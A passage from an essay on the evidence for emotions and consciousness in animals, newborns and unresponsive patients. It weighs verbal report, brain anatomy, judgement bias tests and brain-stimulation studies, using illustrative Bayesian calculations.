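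It would be unfair to hold these failures against readings of dogs if people read one another no better. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the common belief that a person's face reveals their emotion. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the six most studied emotions.

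A scowl can identify anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry (reliability) and seldom scowl when they are not (specificity), and if both hold across situations and cultures. Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough to diagnose an emotion from a face. Some people smile when angry, and some scowl because they are concentrating.

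Bayes' rule shows how a scowl can be evidence of anger and still mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that people scowl three times as often when angry as when not, and that a colleague is angry one time in ten. The prior odds of anger are 1 to 9, so a scowl raises them to 1 to 3, a probability of only 25 per cent. Now suppose an observer has just seen someone take the colleague's parking space, and puts the odds of anger at 3 to 1 before looking at her face. The same scowl raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The participants who watched Oliver were right that the situation matters, even if they gave it too much weight and his behaviour too little.

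Actors are a further test, because they try to make emotions recognisable. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed photographs of actors portraying emotions. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and that similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. Because these were performances, they may reflect actors' ideas of how people look more than people's actual expressions.

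Noë's parents see their child's face, but they also hear the child's voice, know what has just happened, and have seen many earlier tantrums. A dog's owner has the same kinds of evidence, apart from speech. Barrett and colleagues' findings about faces therefore don't show that people are generally ignorant of one another's feelings. The findings do weaken one reason for trusting our readings of people far more than our readings of dogs, and they count against the view that a glance at either is enough to tell what it feels.

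An emotion may also have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, and argues that emotions evolved visible expressions when showing them to others did more good than harm. An animal that hides an injury from a predator may be in as much pain as one that cries out to its mother. Failing to see envy in a colleague's face is a poor reason to conclude that she feels none, and the blacked-out clips are no better a reason to conclude that Oliver felt nothing about the vacuum cleaner.

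## What verbal report adds in the human case

Someone who cannot tell from a colleague's face whether she is envious can ask her. She may lie, but Oliver could not answer a question about the vacuum cleaner at all. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who prefers to speak of survival circuits in animals, thinks this difference defeats the shared-uncertainty argument.

In an extract from his book *The Deep History of Ourselves*, LeDoux answers the argument by saying that researchers can often tell whether a person did something consciously, but have no comparable way of telling with an animal. If he is right, we have better evidence of consciousness in people than in animals.

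LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, is comfortable saying that some animals probably have conscious experiences, and he admits that he sees human-like emotions in pets, as everybody does. But he objects to scientists who treat an animal's behaviour as proof of these states.

### Masking and blindsight

In a masking experiment, a researcher flashes a picture of something, such as a snake, then immediately shows a second picture for longer. The second picture masks the first, and people say they saw no snake. Yet they may sweat, their pupils may widen, or they may press a button in a way that shows their brains have processed the snake. If the researcher changes the timing so that the snake becomes visible, people respond in these ways and also say they saw it.

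The bodily responses occur in both conditions, but the report occurs in only one. LeDoux calls verbal report the gold standard in research on human consciousness because people can report only what they are aware of. He means a sincere, intentional report, not an automatic cry.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people sweat at 60 per cent of the snakes they consciously see and 40 per cent of masked ones, but say "snake" for 95 per cent of those they consciously see and 1 per cent of masked ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of awareness is then 1.5 for sweating and 95 for the verbal report, but a rat can give us only responses like sweating.

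Some people with damage to the visual cortex show a similar split, called blindsight. They say they cannot see, but they respond to things in front of them. LeDoux (2014), in *Coming to terms with fear*, cites studies in which threatening pictures produced bodily responses in such patients and activated the amygdala, a brain structure that helps detect danger. The patients were unaware of the pictures and had no obvious feeling of fear. Healthy people who see masked threats also report no particular feeling, even when researchers tell them to look for one.

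Larry Weiskrantz, a researcher on consciousness, concluded that an animal's correct response to something it sees does not show that it is conscious of seeing it. He is right that the response is not proof, but it may still be evidence. Masking and blindsight are unusual conditions, since masking weakens the visual input and blindsight results from brain damage. LeDoux acknowledges that people sometimes learn less well from masked threats, which he attributes to the poor quality of the input. A healthy rat that freezes in front of a cat has a clear view of it. The closest human case is a person looking straight at a snake, who usually reports fear.

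Researchers also disagree about when they can rule out consciousness. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, say this is difficult even when healthy adults look at simple pictures, and mention disputes over whether people are conscious of things outside the focus of their attention. Someone might consciously glimpse the snake but lose the experience before she could report it. The masking experiment would then count a conscious response as unconscious.

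### Freezing without felt fear

LeDoux spent much of his career studying how rats learn about danger. A researcher plays a tone and gives a rat a mild shock to its feet. Later the tone alone makes the rat freeze and changes its heart rate and blood pressure. The pairing has strengthened connections in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, so the tone now activates cells there. These cells pass the signal to the central nucleus, which triggers the freezing. LeDoux can explain each step without mentioning conscious fear. He used to call this circuit the fear system, but he now considers that name a mistake and calls it a defensive survival circuit.

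Studies of people with brain damage support him. Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, can leave people unable to remember the training, though their bodies still respond to the signal. People with damage to the amygdala can remember the training but show no bodily response to the signal. One woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides could still feel afraid, so felt fear does not always require it.

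On LeDoux's account, the senses send information about a threat along two routes. One leads to the amygdala, which controls the body's defences, such as freezing. The other leads to areas of the cortex that combine the information with memories to produce a conscious feeling of fear. The feeling and the freezing often occur together, but the feeling does not cause the freezing. Jaak Panksepp, by contrast, located the feeling in the older circuits beneath the cortex.

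Part of this dispute is about words. Emotions in Damasio's sense need not be felt, so the circuits LeDoux describes do produce emotions. LeDoux denies only that these circuits are enough to produce feelings, but he wants to keep the word "fear" for the feeling. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2018) prefers to use "fear" for the state that motivates action, whether or not it involves a feeling.

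LeDoux also cites the search for anxiety drugs, which has produced few better treatments after decades of research. Companies tested drugs on rodents, assuming that a drug that made rats less timid would make people feel less afraid. He suspects that many of these drugs make patients less jittery and less inclined to avoid things but leave them feeling anxious, though he grants that some people get relief, perhaps indirectly. These failures are weak evidence for separate circuits, since drugs for many other illnesses also work in rodents and then fail in people.

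His comparison with microbes is more persuasive. Bacteria have no nervous system, yet they move away from harmful molecules, so withdrawal from harm isn't by itself good evidence of feeling. But a rat's defences can involve much more than withdrawal. The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck and how to move it forward* describes threat behaviour that depends on a model in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the front of the brain. The model links direct and indirect signs of danger and coordinates the amygdala's simpler associations. Such a model need not be conscious, but it makes the rat less like a bacterium.

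Even if LeDoux is right that fear does not cause freezing, freezing may still be evidence of fear. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a good sign of one because low pressure produces both. In people, visible danger usually produces both defensive behaviour and felt fear. Whether it does the same in rats depends on whether rats have whatever produces the feeling in people, so LeDoux needs an argument about rat brains.

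### The front of the brain

When people can report a picture, their visual cortex and their lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, are both active. When the picture is masked so that they can't report it, only the visual cortex is active. LeDoux takes this as evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps make experiences conscious. Monkeys and apes also have lateral prefrontal areas, but other mammals don't. The frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, has circuits found only in humans, and studies link it to awareness of oneself as the one having an experience. LeDoux concludes that animals without these areas and circuits are unlikely to have the kinds of experience people have.

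But the lateral prefrontal cortex may instead be active because someone who sees a snake in an experiment also prepares to report it. Paul and colleagues point out that researchers have trouble separating the brain activity that constitutes an experience from activity that leads to it or follows from it. They call the link between this part of the brain and consciousness controversial. If researchers identify consciousness by what people report, they may mistake the brain mechanisms for reporting an experience for the mechanisms of experience itself, and then conclude that animals lack experience because they lack the mechanisms for reporting it.

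LeDoux admits that his theory is speculative. He says one could imagine a version based on areas of the medial prefrontal cortex that other mammals share with us. He also borrows the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between three kinds of consciousness. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as someone with a past and a possible future, and LeDoux thinks it may be unique to people. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts, such as that something is food or is dangerous, and other primates may have it. Anoetic consciousness is a vaguer awareness of the body and its surroundings, without concepts, and many other animals may have that.

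A dog with only the simplest of these could still feel something when it trembled in the bath. The argument from anatomy is therefore better support for the claim that a dog's fear differs from ours than for the claim that the dog feels none. In a passage Birch quotes in a review, LeDoux calls his own picture of consciousness "extremely anthropocentric" and thinks it should be.

### Trusting what people say

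Harnad calls the problem of other minds within our species "a relatively minor one", largely because people can talk. But he also credits our ability to read one another's behaviour, as well as findings from behavioural research and brain scans.

Language lets people describe what they feel in detail. A woman with toothache can say that the pain began on Tuesday, throbs at night and gets worse when she drinks cold water. Her dentist can check whether these details are consistent with each other and with the condition of the tooth. If she winces, she can explain that she is nervous and that nothing hurts. A dog that whimpers at the vet's can't say whether it is frightened or in pain.

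One reply is that trusting a report already assumes a mind behind it. If a loudspeaker plays a recording of someone saying "my back hurts", nobody concludes that the loudspeaker is in pain. LeDoux requires a report to be sincere, and only something with a mind can be sincere, so reports cannot answer radical doubt about other minds. LeDoux (2015) more or less concedes this in *Feelings*, where he writes that attributing consciousness to others takes some "faith in unprovable assumptions", and that the assumption is fairly safe for people because human brains are all wired the same way.

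Trusting verbal reports brings back Mill's argument from analogy. A researcher can look at the screen herself and notice that she reports the snake only when she sees it. She then assumes that other people, whose brains are like hers, report their experiences in the same way. Other people are much more like her than a rat is, so LeDoux can still say that we have better evidence about people. But someone who infers that a chimpanzee feels fear because its brain is similar to ours makes a weaker version of an assumption that LeDoux also makes.

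Another reply is that reports are often wrong. As a student, LeDoux worked with the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga on patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. The researchers showed one patient's left half a chicken claw and his right half a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, they gave the right half an instruction to wave, and the patient explained that he thought he had seen a friend through the window.

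These explanations seem to have been sincere, but they were false. They were about why the patients had acted, however, and people may be better judges of whether they are in pain than of why they picked up a shovel. The experiments also raise a more serious problem for LeDoux. The right half of the patient's brain had registered the snow well enough to guide his choice of a shovel, but he could not report it. If he was in some way aware of the snow, his speech would not have revealed it. A person's failure to report something is therefore weaker evidence that he was unaware of it than a report is that he was aware, and the masking experiment relies on both kinds of evidence.

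Paul and colleagues list more ordinary faults in verbal report. Some people are poor at recognising their emotions or putting them into words, others lie, and memory distorts reports of past feelings. They still call verbal report the gold standard for healthy adults, and it can be useful despite these faults. If people said they were in pain 90% of the time when they were and 5% of the time when they were not, a report of pain would multiply the odds that the person was in pain by 18.

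### Words and other expressions

Andrews sees "no justification for privileging verbal report over other means of communication or expression". The masking experiments provide one reason to trust a report more than sweating, because the report disappears when awareness does, while the sweating may continue. This reason has little to do with words, since the person is answering a question about what she saw and could answer by nodding or pressing a button. LeDoux agrees that people can report conscious states without speaking. Words make it easy to ask the question and to be sure that she has understood it. Experimenters seeking comparable answers from monkeys had to train them.

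Andrews has a stronger case when the subject cannot speak. A newborn cannot say that it hurts, so its silence is no evidence against pain, and the same is true of a dog. LeDoux accepts this too, and says that the importance of verbal report as a method does not mean that infants, adults with impaired language or animals lack consciousness.

### Surgery on newborns

Many doctors nevertheless treated newborns as if they felt little or nothing. One common operation closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts by itself after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s that 77 per cent of newborns having this operation received only muscle relaxants, sometimes with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants do not relieve pain, but they prevent movement, so these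 babies could not struggle.

Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, review the reasons doctors gave for doubting that newborns feel pain. Early studies had suggested that newborns reacted to pinpricks without using the cortex. Doctors also thought that babies might not remember pain and so could not interpret it as adults do. They noted too that newborns' nerves do not yet have all their myelin, the fatty covering that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey answered that pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and that the shorter distances in a baby's body make up for slower nerves. The fibres that carry sensory signals to the cortex connect there between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation, well before a normal birth.

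The doctors may not all have doubted that babies felt pain. According to *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, many of those who withheld painkillers cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. An anaesthetist could have believed that a premature baby felt pain and still have withheld opiates for fear that they would kill it.

Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested this in the 1980s. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), they randomly divided 16 premature babies into two groups of eight. All had the operation on the ductus with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and one group also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger changes in blood sugar and in adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones. Their urine still showed more signs of protein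 breakdown on the second and third days after surgery. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications, and Yuki and colleagues add that the fentanyl group needed less help from ventilators. In another trial, of 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery, those given the anaesthetic gas halothane also had lower levels of stress hormones and fewer complications.

Releasing hormones, like sweating, is a bodily response, so LeDoux could accept these results and still ask whether the babies felt anything. Anand and Hickey say that, strictly speaking, one should discuss nociception in newborns (the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli) rather than pain, and they argue that nociception matters medically whatever one thinks about consciousness. They also report that newborns' stress responses to surgery were three to five times as large as adults', though shorter. They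 suggest that lighter anaesthesia may explain the difference, and a larger stress response does not mean that the babies felt proportionally more pain.

Newborns' behaviour adds some evidence that they feel pain. In one randomised study, 90 per cent of newborns circumcised without anaesthetic behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16 per cent of those not circumcised. A similar study found no such changes in babies circumcised under local anaesthetic. Trained listeners can also reliably tell a newborn's cry of pain from a cry of hunger or fear.

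The evidence makes a good case that newborns feel pain. Adults, who have the same kind of body and brain, say that fentanyl relieves their pain, and the drug also suppresses newborns' responses to surgery. Almost every newborn will later be able to report pain, and it would be strange if pain began only when a child learned the word for it.

LeDoux says that babies and animals may have experiences, and in some cases probably do, but that claims about either often rest more on intuition than on data. He therefore avoids the selective scepticism that Rollin found in the pain researcher. But his argument from anatomy is less convincing when applied to a newborn, whose prefrontal cortex is immature and who has no idea of itself as a person with a past. If he says that a newborn's pain requires only a simpler kind of consciousness, he has less reason to deny that kind to a dog.

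### Patients who do not respond

Adults with severe brain injuries may also be unable to report. Doctors ask them to squeeze a hand or look at an object, and a patient may fail because she is unaware or because she cannot control her body. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2006, in which researchers asked a patient diagnosed as vegetative (awake but unaware) to imagine playing tennis and walking through the rooms of her house. They scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and could not distinguish her brain responses from those of healthy volunteers.

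Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 adults at six centres. Each patient had fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) or both. Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded to commands on at least one test. Slightly more than half of the 60 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following things with their eyes. The others had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

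The centres first tried their methods on small groups of healthy people, 70 to 100 per cent of whom produced the expected responses. But among 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43, or 38 per cent, did so on fMRI or EEG. The tasks may be harder than squeezing a hand, because patients must keep them up for minutes. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed such a test but later recovered enough to say she had understood the task and tried to do it.

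Positive results can be wrong too. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, applied ten published methods of analysing EEG to recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven methods wrongly classed up to 7 per cent of the patients as following commands, and the other three wrongly classed 14 to 23 per cent. Those three also gave positive results for 12 to 27 per cent of comatose patients a day after cardiac arrest. With one method, repeating the test raised the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven.

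Suppose that 20 per cent of apparently unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that a test detects 38 per cent of those who can. If the test also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of those who cannot, a positive result raises the probability that a patient can follow commands from 20 per cent to about 66 per cent. If the false-positive rate is 23 per cent, a positive result raises it only to about 29 per cent. Even at the lower false-positive rate, a negative result reduces the probability only to about 14 per cent.

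Some of the 60 patients may therefore have been false positives, especially among the 13 who had only EEG. But all three error-prone methods also detected real responses. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the statistics of one method, it gave a positive result for only 0.8 per cent of new patients who had received no commands, and it still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements. The positive results are also unlikely to be all noise, because in a study Hawkins cites, unresponsive patients who passed such a test were more than four times as likely as the others to be fairly independent a year later.

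A patient who imagines tennis when asked is doing something close to reporting. She has understood a request and decided to follow it, and the scanner shows the result. This is good evidence that she is aware, but it does not show whether she is in pain or afraid. Researchers believe she is imagining tennis partly because her brain activity resembles that of volunteers who can say they were imagining it.

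Doctors have less evidence to rely on when they assess pain. In 1994 an American task force said that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not be conscious of pain, and some doctors still regard these patients' grimaces and cries as reflexes. Hawkins thinks this overstates what anyone knows. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* says that pain in people with disorders of consciousness often goes unassessed and undertreated.

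### How much of this extends to animals

We have good reason to believe that newborns feel pain and that some unresponsive patients are aware, though neither can tell us. So we can be justified in believing that a being has an experience without a verbal report from that being. But our reasons depend heavily on other people's reports. We know that fentanyl relieves felt pain, and that a certain pattern of brain activity goes with imagining tennis, because people who can speak have told us.

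A vet could repeat the fentanyl trial with puppies. If their stress hormones fell, this would be as good evidence as it was in babies that the drug had blocked the body's response to injury. But to conclude that the drug had also relieved a feeling, the vet would have to rely on reports from humans, whose ancestors separated from those of dogs tens of millions of years ago. Sober's argument gives some reason to rely on those reports if the responses are homologous, but inferring from humans to puppies is a larger step than inferring from adults to babies.

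A puppy will never be able to tell us what it felt. Babies grow up to describe pain, even though they don't remember their operations. Most adults with brain injuries could describe pain before they were injured, and a few recover and can say what they were aware of. Those few give researchers some record of how often tests for awareness are right, which no animal has ever provided.

Researchers can compare animals' brain activity with that of people, at least in species whose brains resemble ours. *Transcranial direct current stimulation modulates primate brain dynamics across states of consciousness* reports that when a weak current was passed through the front of the brain in anaesthetised macaques, their brain activity partly regained its richness, but their behaviour did not return. The paper compares this with unresponsive patients who can follow commands in a scanner, whose brain activity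 is less closely tied to the brain's physical wiring than that of patients who can't. The similarity is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the macaques were partly aware, but the patients had also followed commands, which the macaques had not done. An octopus would be harder still to assess, because it has no cortex to compare with a patient's.

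## What experiments show when the subject cannot report

An animal that cannot report its feelings may still do things that a feeling would help to explain. Under inference to the best explanation, which Negro and Mudrik combine with analogy, we may believe that a rat is miserable if misery best explains what it does.

### Feelings as unobserved causes

Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that this kind of inference justifies our belief in other minds. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what their instruments record. On Pargetter's account, we likewise believe that other people have mental states because those states best explain what people do. He dismisses the hypotheses that only my own behaviour has mental causes and that other people's mental states are entirely unlike mine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this form of argument is widely accepted,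 and David Chalmers doubts that anyone will find a better one.

Pargetter's argument has an advantage over Sober's for animals very unlike us, such as octopuses. Sober reasons from shared ancestry, which gives little support for attributing a mind to an octopus. Pargetter's argument requires only that a mind explain the octopus's behavior better than anything else would, even if the octopus doesn't resemble a person.

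The inference that others have feelings is strongest when there is a lot to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals points out that people discuss their experiences in great detail, and that their faces and actions mostly agree with what they say. If other people felt nothing, they would all have to share the same elaborate delusion. A trout gives us much less to explain, so explanations that leave out feelings are more plausible.

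Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that Pargetter's comparison with electrons fails even for people. Physicists have precise measurements, whereas someone who sees a neighbour shout and slam a door has only rough evidence from behaviour. Melnyk argues that this evidence isn't enough unless the observer can also draw on his own experience. Many inner states could make a person slam a door, and the observer thinks of anger partly because he knows what anger feels like and what it makes him do. Melnyk concludes that a full answer to the problem of other minds may need several kinds of argument.

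Scientists who study animals face a similar difficulty, called the extrapolator's circle. Their reasons for thinking that a crab rubs its claw because of pain, and not some unconscious process, come from research on people.

### What a feeling would explain

In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers raises the more basic worry that conscious experience may not explain behavior. A shopper picks the reddest tomato, and a monkey picks the reddest fruit. Both see that the fruit is red, take redness as a sign of ripeness, and want ripe fruit. The shopper also has a conscious experience of the red, but Carruthers thinks she would have made the same choice without it, so the experience does not explain her choice. In what he calls the "in virtue of" illusion, people notice that conscious experiences accompany their actions and conclude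 that the actions happen because the experiences are conscious.

Carruthers accepts a higher-order theory, on which a perception or emotion is conscious only if it is available to a faculty for thinking about one's own mental states. He thinks most animals probably lack that faculty. He suspects that we believe animals have conscious emotions because, when we wonder what a dog's fear is like, we imagine it from the inside, and we have no idea how to imagine a fear that isn't felt.

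Research on vision gives Carruthers some support. The brain has one visual system that guides movements such as closing the fingers around a cup, and another that supports planning and recognition. Only the second produces conscious experience in people, although most people would suppose that what they consciously see steers their fingers. But the shopper uses the second system to choose her tomato. To show that the experience makes no difference to her choice, Carruthers must rely on his own theory, and he admits that there is no independent evidence for the claim.

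William James gave a reason to think that feelings do have effects. If pleasure and pain did nothing, he wrote in 1890, we could not explain why being burned isn't pleasant and breathing isn't agony. Natural selection could have matched feelings to an animal's needs only if feelings affected what the animal did. Someone on Carruthers's side could reply that selection shaped the underlying brain states and that the feelings merely come with them. But they would still have to explain why the brain state that makes us pull away from a flame comes with pain and not delight.

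An experimental result is evidence that an animal feels an emotion, rather than having it unconsciously, only if the result is more likely when the emotion is felt. Researchers disagree about which results meet this condition because they disagree about what consciousness is for. Birch proposes starting from the modest "facilitation hypothesis" that consciously perceiving something makes a group of mental abilities easier to use in dealing with it. Researchers can look for those abilities in animals, but since Birch claims only that consciousness helps, finding one would make consciousness more likely without proving it.

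### Good states and bad states

Most experiments on animal emotion try to establish only whether an animal's state is good or bad for it, which Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022) call valence in *Bridging the Gap*. They treat which emotion it is and whether the animal feels it as separate questions. A rat could be in a bad state without being afraid, for example.

Researchers who study people can begin with what people say they feel and then see which bodily changes and situations go with it. With animals, they have to assume what the animal feels in at least some cases before they can test a new measure. Mendl and colleagues call this establishing the "ground truth", and they suggest basing it on rewards (anything an animal will work to get) and punishers (anything it will work to escape or avoid). Researchers can then assume that an animal is in a good state when it gets or expects a reward,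 or when a punisher fails to arrive, and in a bad state when the reverse happens.

This rule applies to any species that can learn, and it avoids some of the mistakes people make when they imagine themselves in an animal's place. Many people are afraid in the dark, but a rat is more likely to be afraid in a brightly lit open space. People may also overlook smells and sounds that matter to a rat. However, the rule can't show whether an animal feels anything, because it defines a bad state by what the animal does. By this definition, a worm or a sea slug can be in a bad state too.

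Identifying a particular emotion takes further assumptions. Researchers in France led by Lara Désiré presented sheep with things that were sudden or unfamiliar. Sudden things startled the sheep and raised their heart rates, while unfamiliar things made them turn to look. People tend to report fear when something is sudden, unfamiliar, unpleasant and unpredictable, so one can infer that the same combination puts sheep in a state like fear. The inference depends on sheep evaluating events much as people do, and Mendl and colleagues think it becomes less plausible for animals more distantly related to humans.

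Some researchers prefer terms such as "fear-like" to leave open whether the animal feels anything. Some critics think the suffix denies that animals have feelings, and others think it suggests that they do. The suffix is useful as long as researchers explain what they mean by it, though newspapers will probably shorten "fear-like" to "fear".

### Optimistic and pessimistic animals

People who say they feel low tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation is ambiguous. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl used this fact to design a four-step test of valence for rats, now known as the judgement bias test.

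1. They taught each rat to press a lever when it heard a certain tone, which earned it food.
2. They taught it not to press when it heard a tone of a different pitch, because pressing then set off an unpleasant noise.
3. They kept some of the rats in predictable conditions and disturbed the others' housing at unpredictable times.
4. They played tones with pitches between the two that the rats had learned.

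A rat that presses the lever at an in-between tone acts as if food will follow, and one that holds back acts as if noise will. The rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press at the tones closest to the food tone, and tended to press less often. They behaved like people who feel low and expect fewer good things to happen.

Holding back isn't always a sign of expecting the worst, however. Suppose the rat thinks that a tone means food with probability *p*, that the food is worth *R* to it, and that the noise costs it *C*. Pressing is worthwhile if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

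*p* > *C* / (*R* + *C*)

If food has a value of 3 to the rat and the noise has a value of −1, the rat should press whenever it thinks food is more than 25 per cent likely. If the noise has a value of −3, it should press only above 50 per cent. Two rats that both think food is 40 per cent likely can therefore act differently if one minds the noise more. Minding the noise more might still reflect a bad state. But a rat that has just eaten will also hold back, because it values food less, and it may be content. Researchers can partly check for this by measuring how quickly the animals respond to the original food tone. If they are slow to respond to that too, they may be holding back because they are tired or not hungry.

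In 2011 Melissa Bateson and her colleagues ran a similar test on honeybees. The bees learned that one blend of two odours came with sugar and the opposite blend with bitter quinine. The researchers then shook half of them for a minute, as a badger raiding the nest might, and offered all of them blends in between. The shaken bees were more likely than the others to treat these as a sign of quinine and keep their mouthparts in. They also had lower blood levels of dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, which carry signals in the bee's nervous system.

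More recently, researchers have used the test to study what puts animals in a good state. In 2025 Sasha Winkler and colleagues reported on a few bonobos that had learned to expect food in black boxes but not in white. The bonobos were more likely to approach a grey box after hearing a recording of bonobo laughter. The same year, José Romero-González and colleagues found that bumblebees were quicker and more likely to land on ambiguous flowers after spending time with a bee that had just had a sugary treat. The researchers took this to mean that a good state can spread from one bee to another.

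Paul and colleagues note that some studies have found no bias and others have found the opposite of what the researchers expected. A 2020 meta-analysis by Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 effect sizes from 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically on average, but the effect was small. It was larger when the analysis left out the cues the animals had learned in training, as one would expect if mood matters most when a cue is ambiguous. Vikki Neville and colleagues analysed 557 effect sizes from experiments with drugs that change people's moods. The drugs shifted animals' judgements in the predicted direction overall, but the results varied with the type of drug and the dose.

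Mendl and colleagues suspect that many of the inconsistencies arise because researchers misjudged how the animals felt. Larger cages or new toys, for example, may not have put them in a better state. This is plausible, but it makes the test hard to refute, because researchers can explain any failure by saying they misjudged the animals' state. The drug studies help because people can report how the drugs affect their moods.

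Even if the test measures valence perfectly, it may not detect feelings. A well-known telephone survey suggests that people use their feelings as information when they make judgements. People said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had drawn their attention to the weather. They seem to have mistaken a mood caused by the weather for satisfaction with their lives, though researchers now dispute how robust the result is. Piotr Winkielman and colleagues, by contrast, showed thirsty people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a new drink and offered to pay more for it, but reported no change in how they felt. If people's choices can be biased by a state they don't feel, the same may be true of rats.

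Suppose, with invented figures, that a rat in a bad state has a 0.7 probability of feeling it and a bee has a 0.1 probability. If a judgement bias test raises the probability that the animal is in a bad state from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability that it feels bad rises from 0.35 to 0.56 for the rat and from 0.05 to 0.08 for the bee. The result is evidence about how the individual animal is doing, but not about whether animals of its kind feel anything, because the 0.7 and 0.1 don't change.

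People draw opposite conclusions from the bee experiments for this reason. Someone who already thinks bees might feel will see the shaken bees as distressed. Someone who is sure bees feel nothing will conclude that pessimism doesn't require feeling, and will treat pessimism in rats as weaker evidence that rats feel.

### Stimulating the emotional brain

Jaak Panksepp thought that researchers would never settle whether animals feel emotions by studying behaviour alone. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) reviews decades of experiments in which researchers passed a weak electric current through brain regions below the cortex. Depending on the site, an animal might attack, flee, play or search eagerly around its cage. Panksepp distinguished seven emotional systems, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF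 and PLAY. He capitalised the names to show that he did not mean exactly what the ordinary words mean.

An electric current that makes a cat hiss and strike might move its muscles without making it angry. The Nobel laureate Walter Hess produced such attacks in cats and called them "sham rage". Later in life he said he had believed the cats were angry, but had chosen the term so that behaviourists would not dismiss his work.

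Panksepp's main evidence against the muscle explanation is that animals learn to turn the current on at some sites and to escape it at others. Human patients also describe strong emotions when surgeons stimulate the corresponding regions, and these emotions generally match what the animals do. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, produces intense feelings that fade quickly when the current stops. Panksepp concludes that all mammals feel their emotions, and that the feelings arise in these deep regions.

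The experiments are excellent evidence of valence, because the animal's own choices show whether the state is good or bad and the researcher doesn't have to guess. Panksepp admits that the experiments don't reveal "exactly what the animal is feeling", only the broad kind of feeling.

Whether these experiments reveal feelings depends on whether something can be rewarding or punishing without being felt. Panksepp says a sceptic would have to show that rewards and punishments usually work unconsciously in people, and he says no such evidence exists. But Paul and colleagues cite studies in which rats, mice and sheep learned under anaesthesia, including some rats that learned to associate a tone with a shock. Sea slugs, which have no brain like ours, also learn from rewards and punishments. So some learning from punishment probably doesn't require feeling.

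Panksepp's animals did more than form associations, though. They worked to get the current or escape it, which no anaesthetised rat does. Rats can also learn what a particular action will bring, and change what they do when they become thirsty instead of hungry. Some researchers suspect that this flexible learning requires felt pleasure or displeasure, because the animal has to combine what an outcome is with how good it is. Nobody has yet shown that people need to feel anything to learn this way. If they do need to, the animals' flexible choices would be much better evidence of feeling than their reflexes.

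Brain stimulation in people also shows that emotional responses can occur without the corresponding feelings. When surgeons stimulated part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, patients burst out laughing, but only half of them felt amused or happy. In one study, stimulating the amygdala made patients afraid. In a more recent one, it raised patients' heart rates and made their skin sweat without changing anything they could report. Similarly, epileptic seizures confined to the amygdala don't usually come with fear, while those that also involve the cingulate and prefrontal cortex often do.

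These findings make it harder to accept that the deep regions produce feelings on their own. Panksepp replies that assuming a higher region must read out the signal is needlessly complicated. He adds that the deep regions need the least current to produce a reward or punishment, which would be odd if the feeling arose in the cortex. But a process may be easiest to trigger in one place and finish in another. A weak current applied to the eye makes people see flashes of light, yet hardly anyone thinks seeing happens in the eye alone. The patients who described their emotions all had a cortex, so their reports can't show whether the emotions depended on it.

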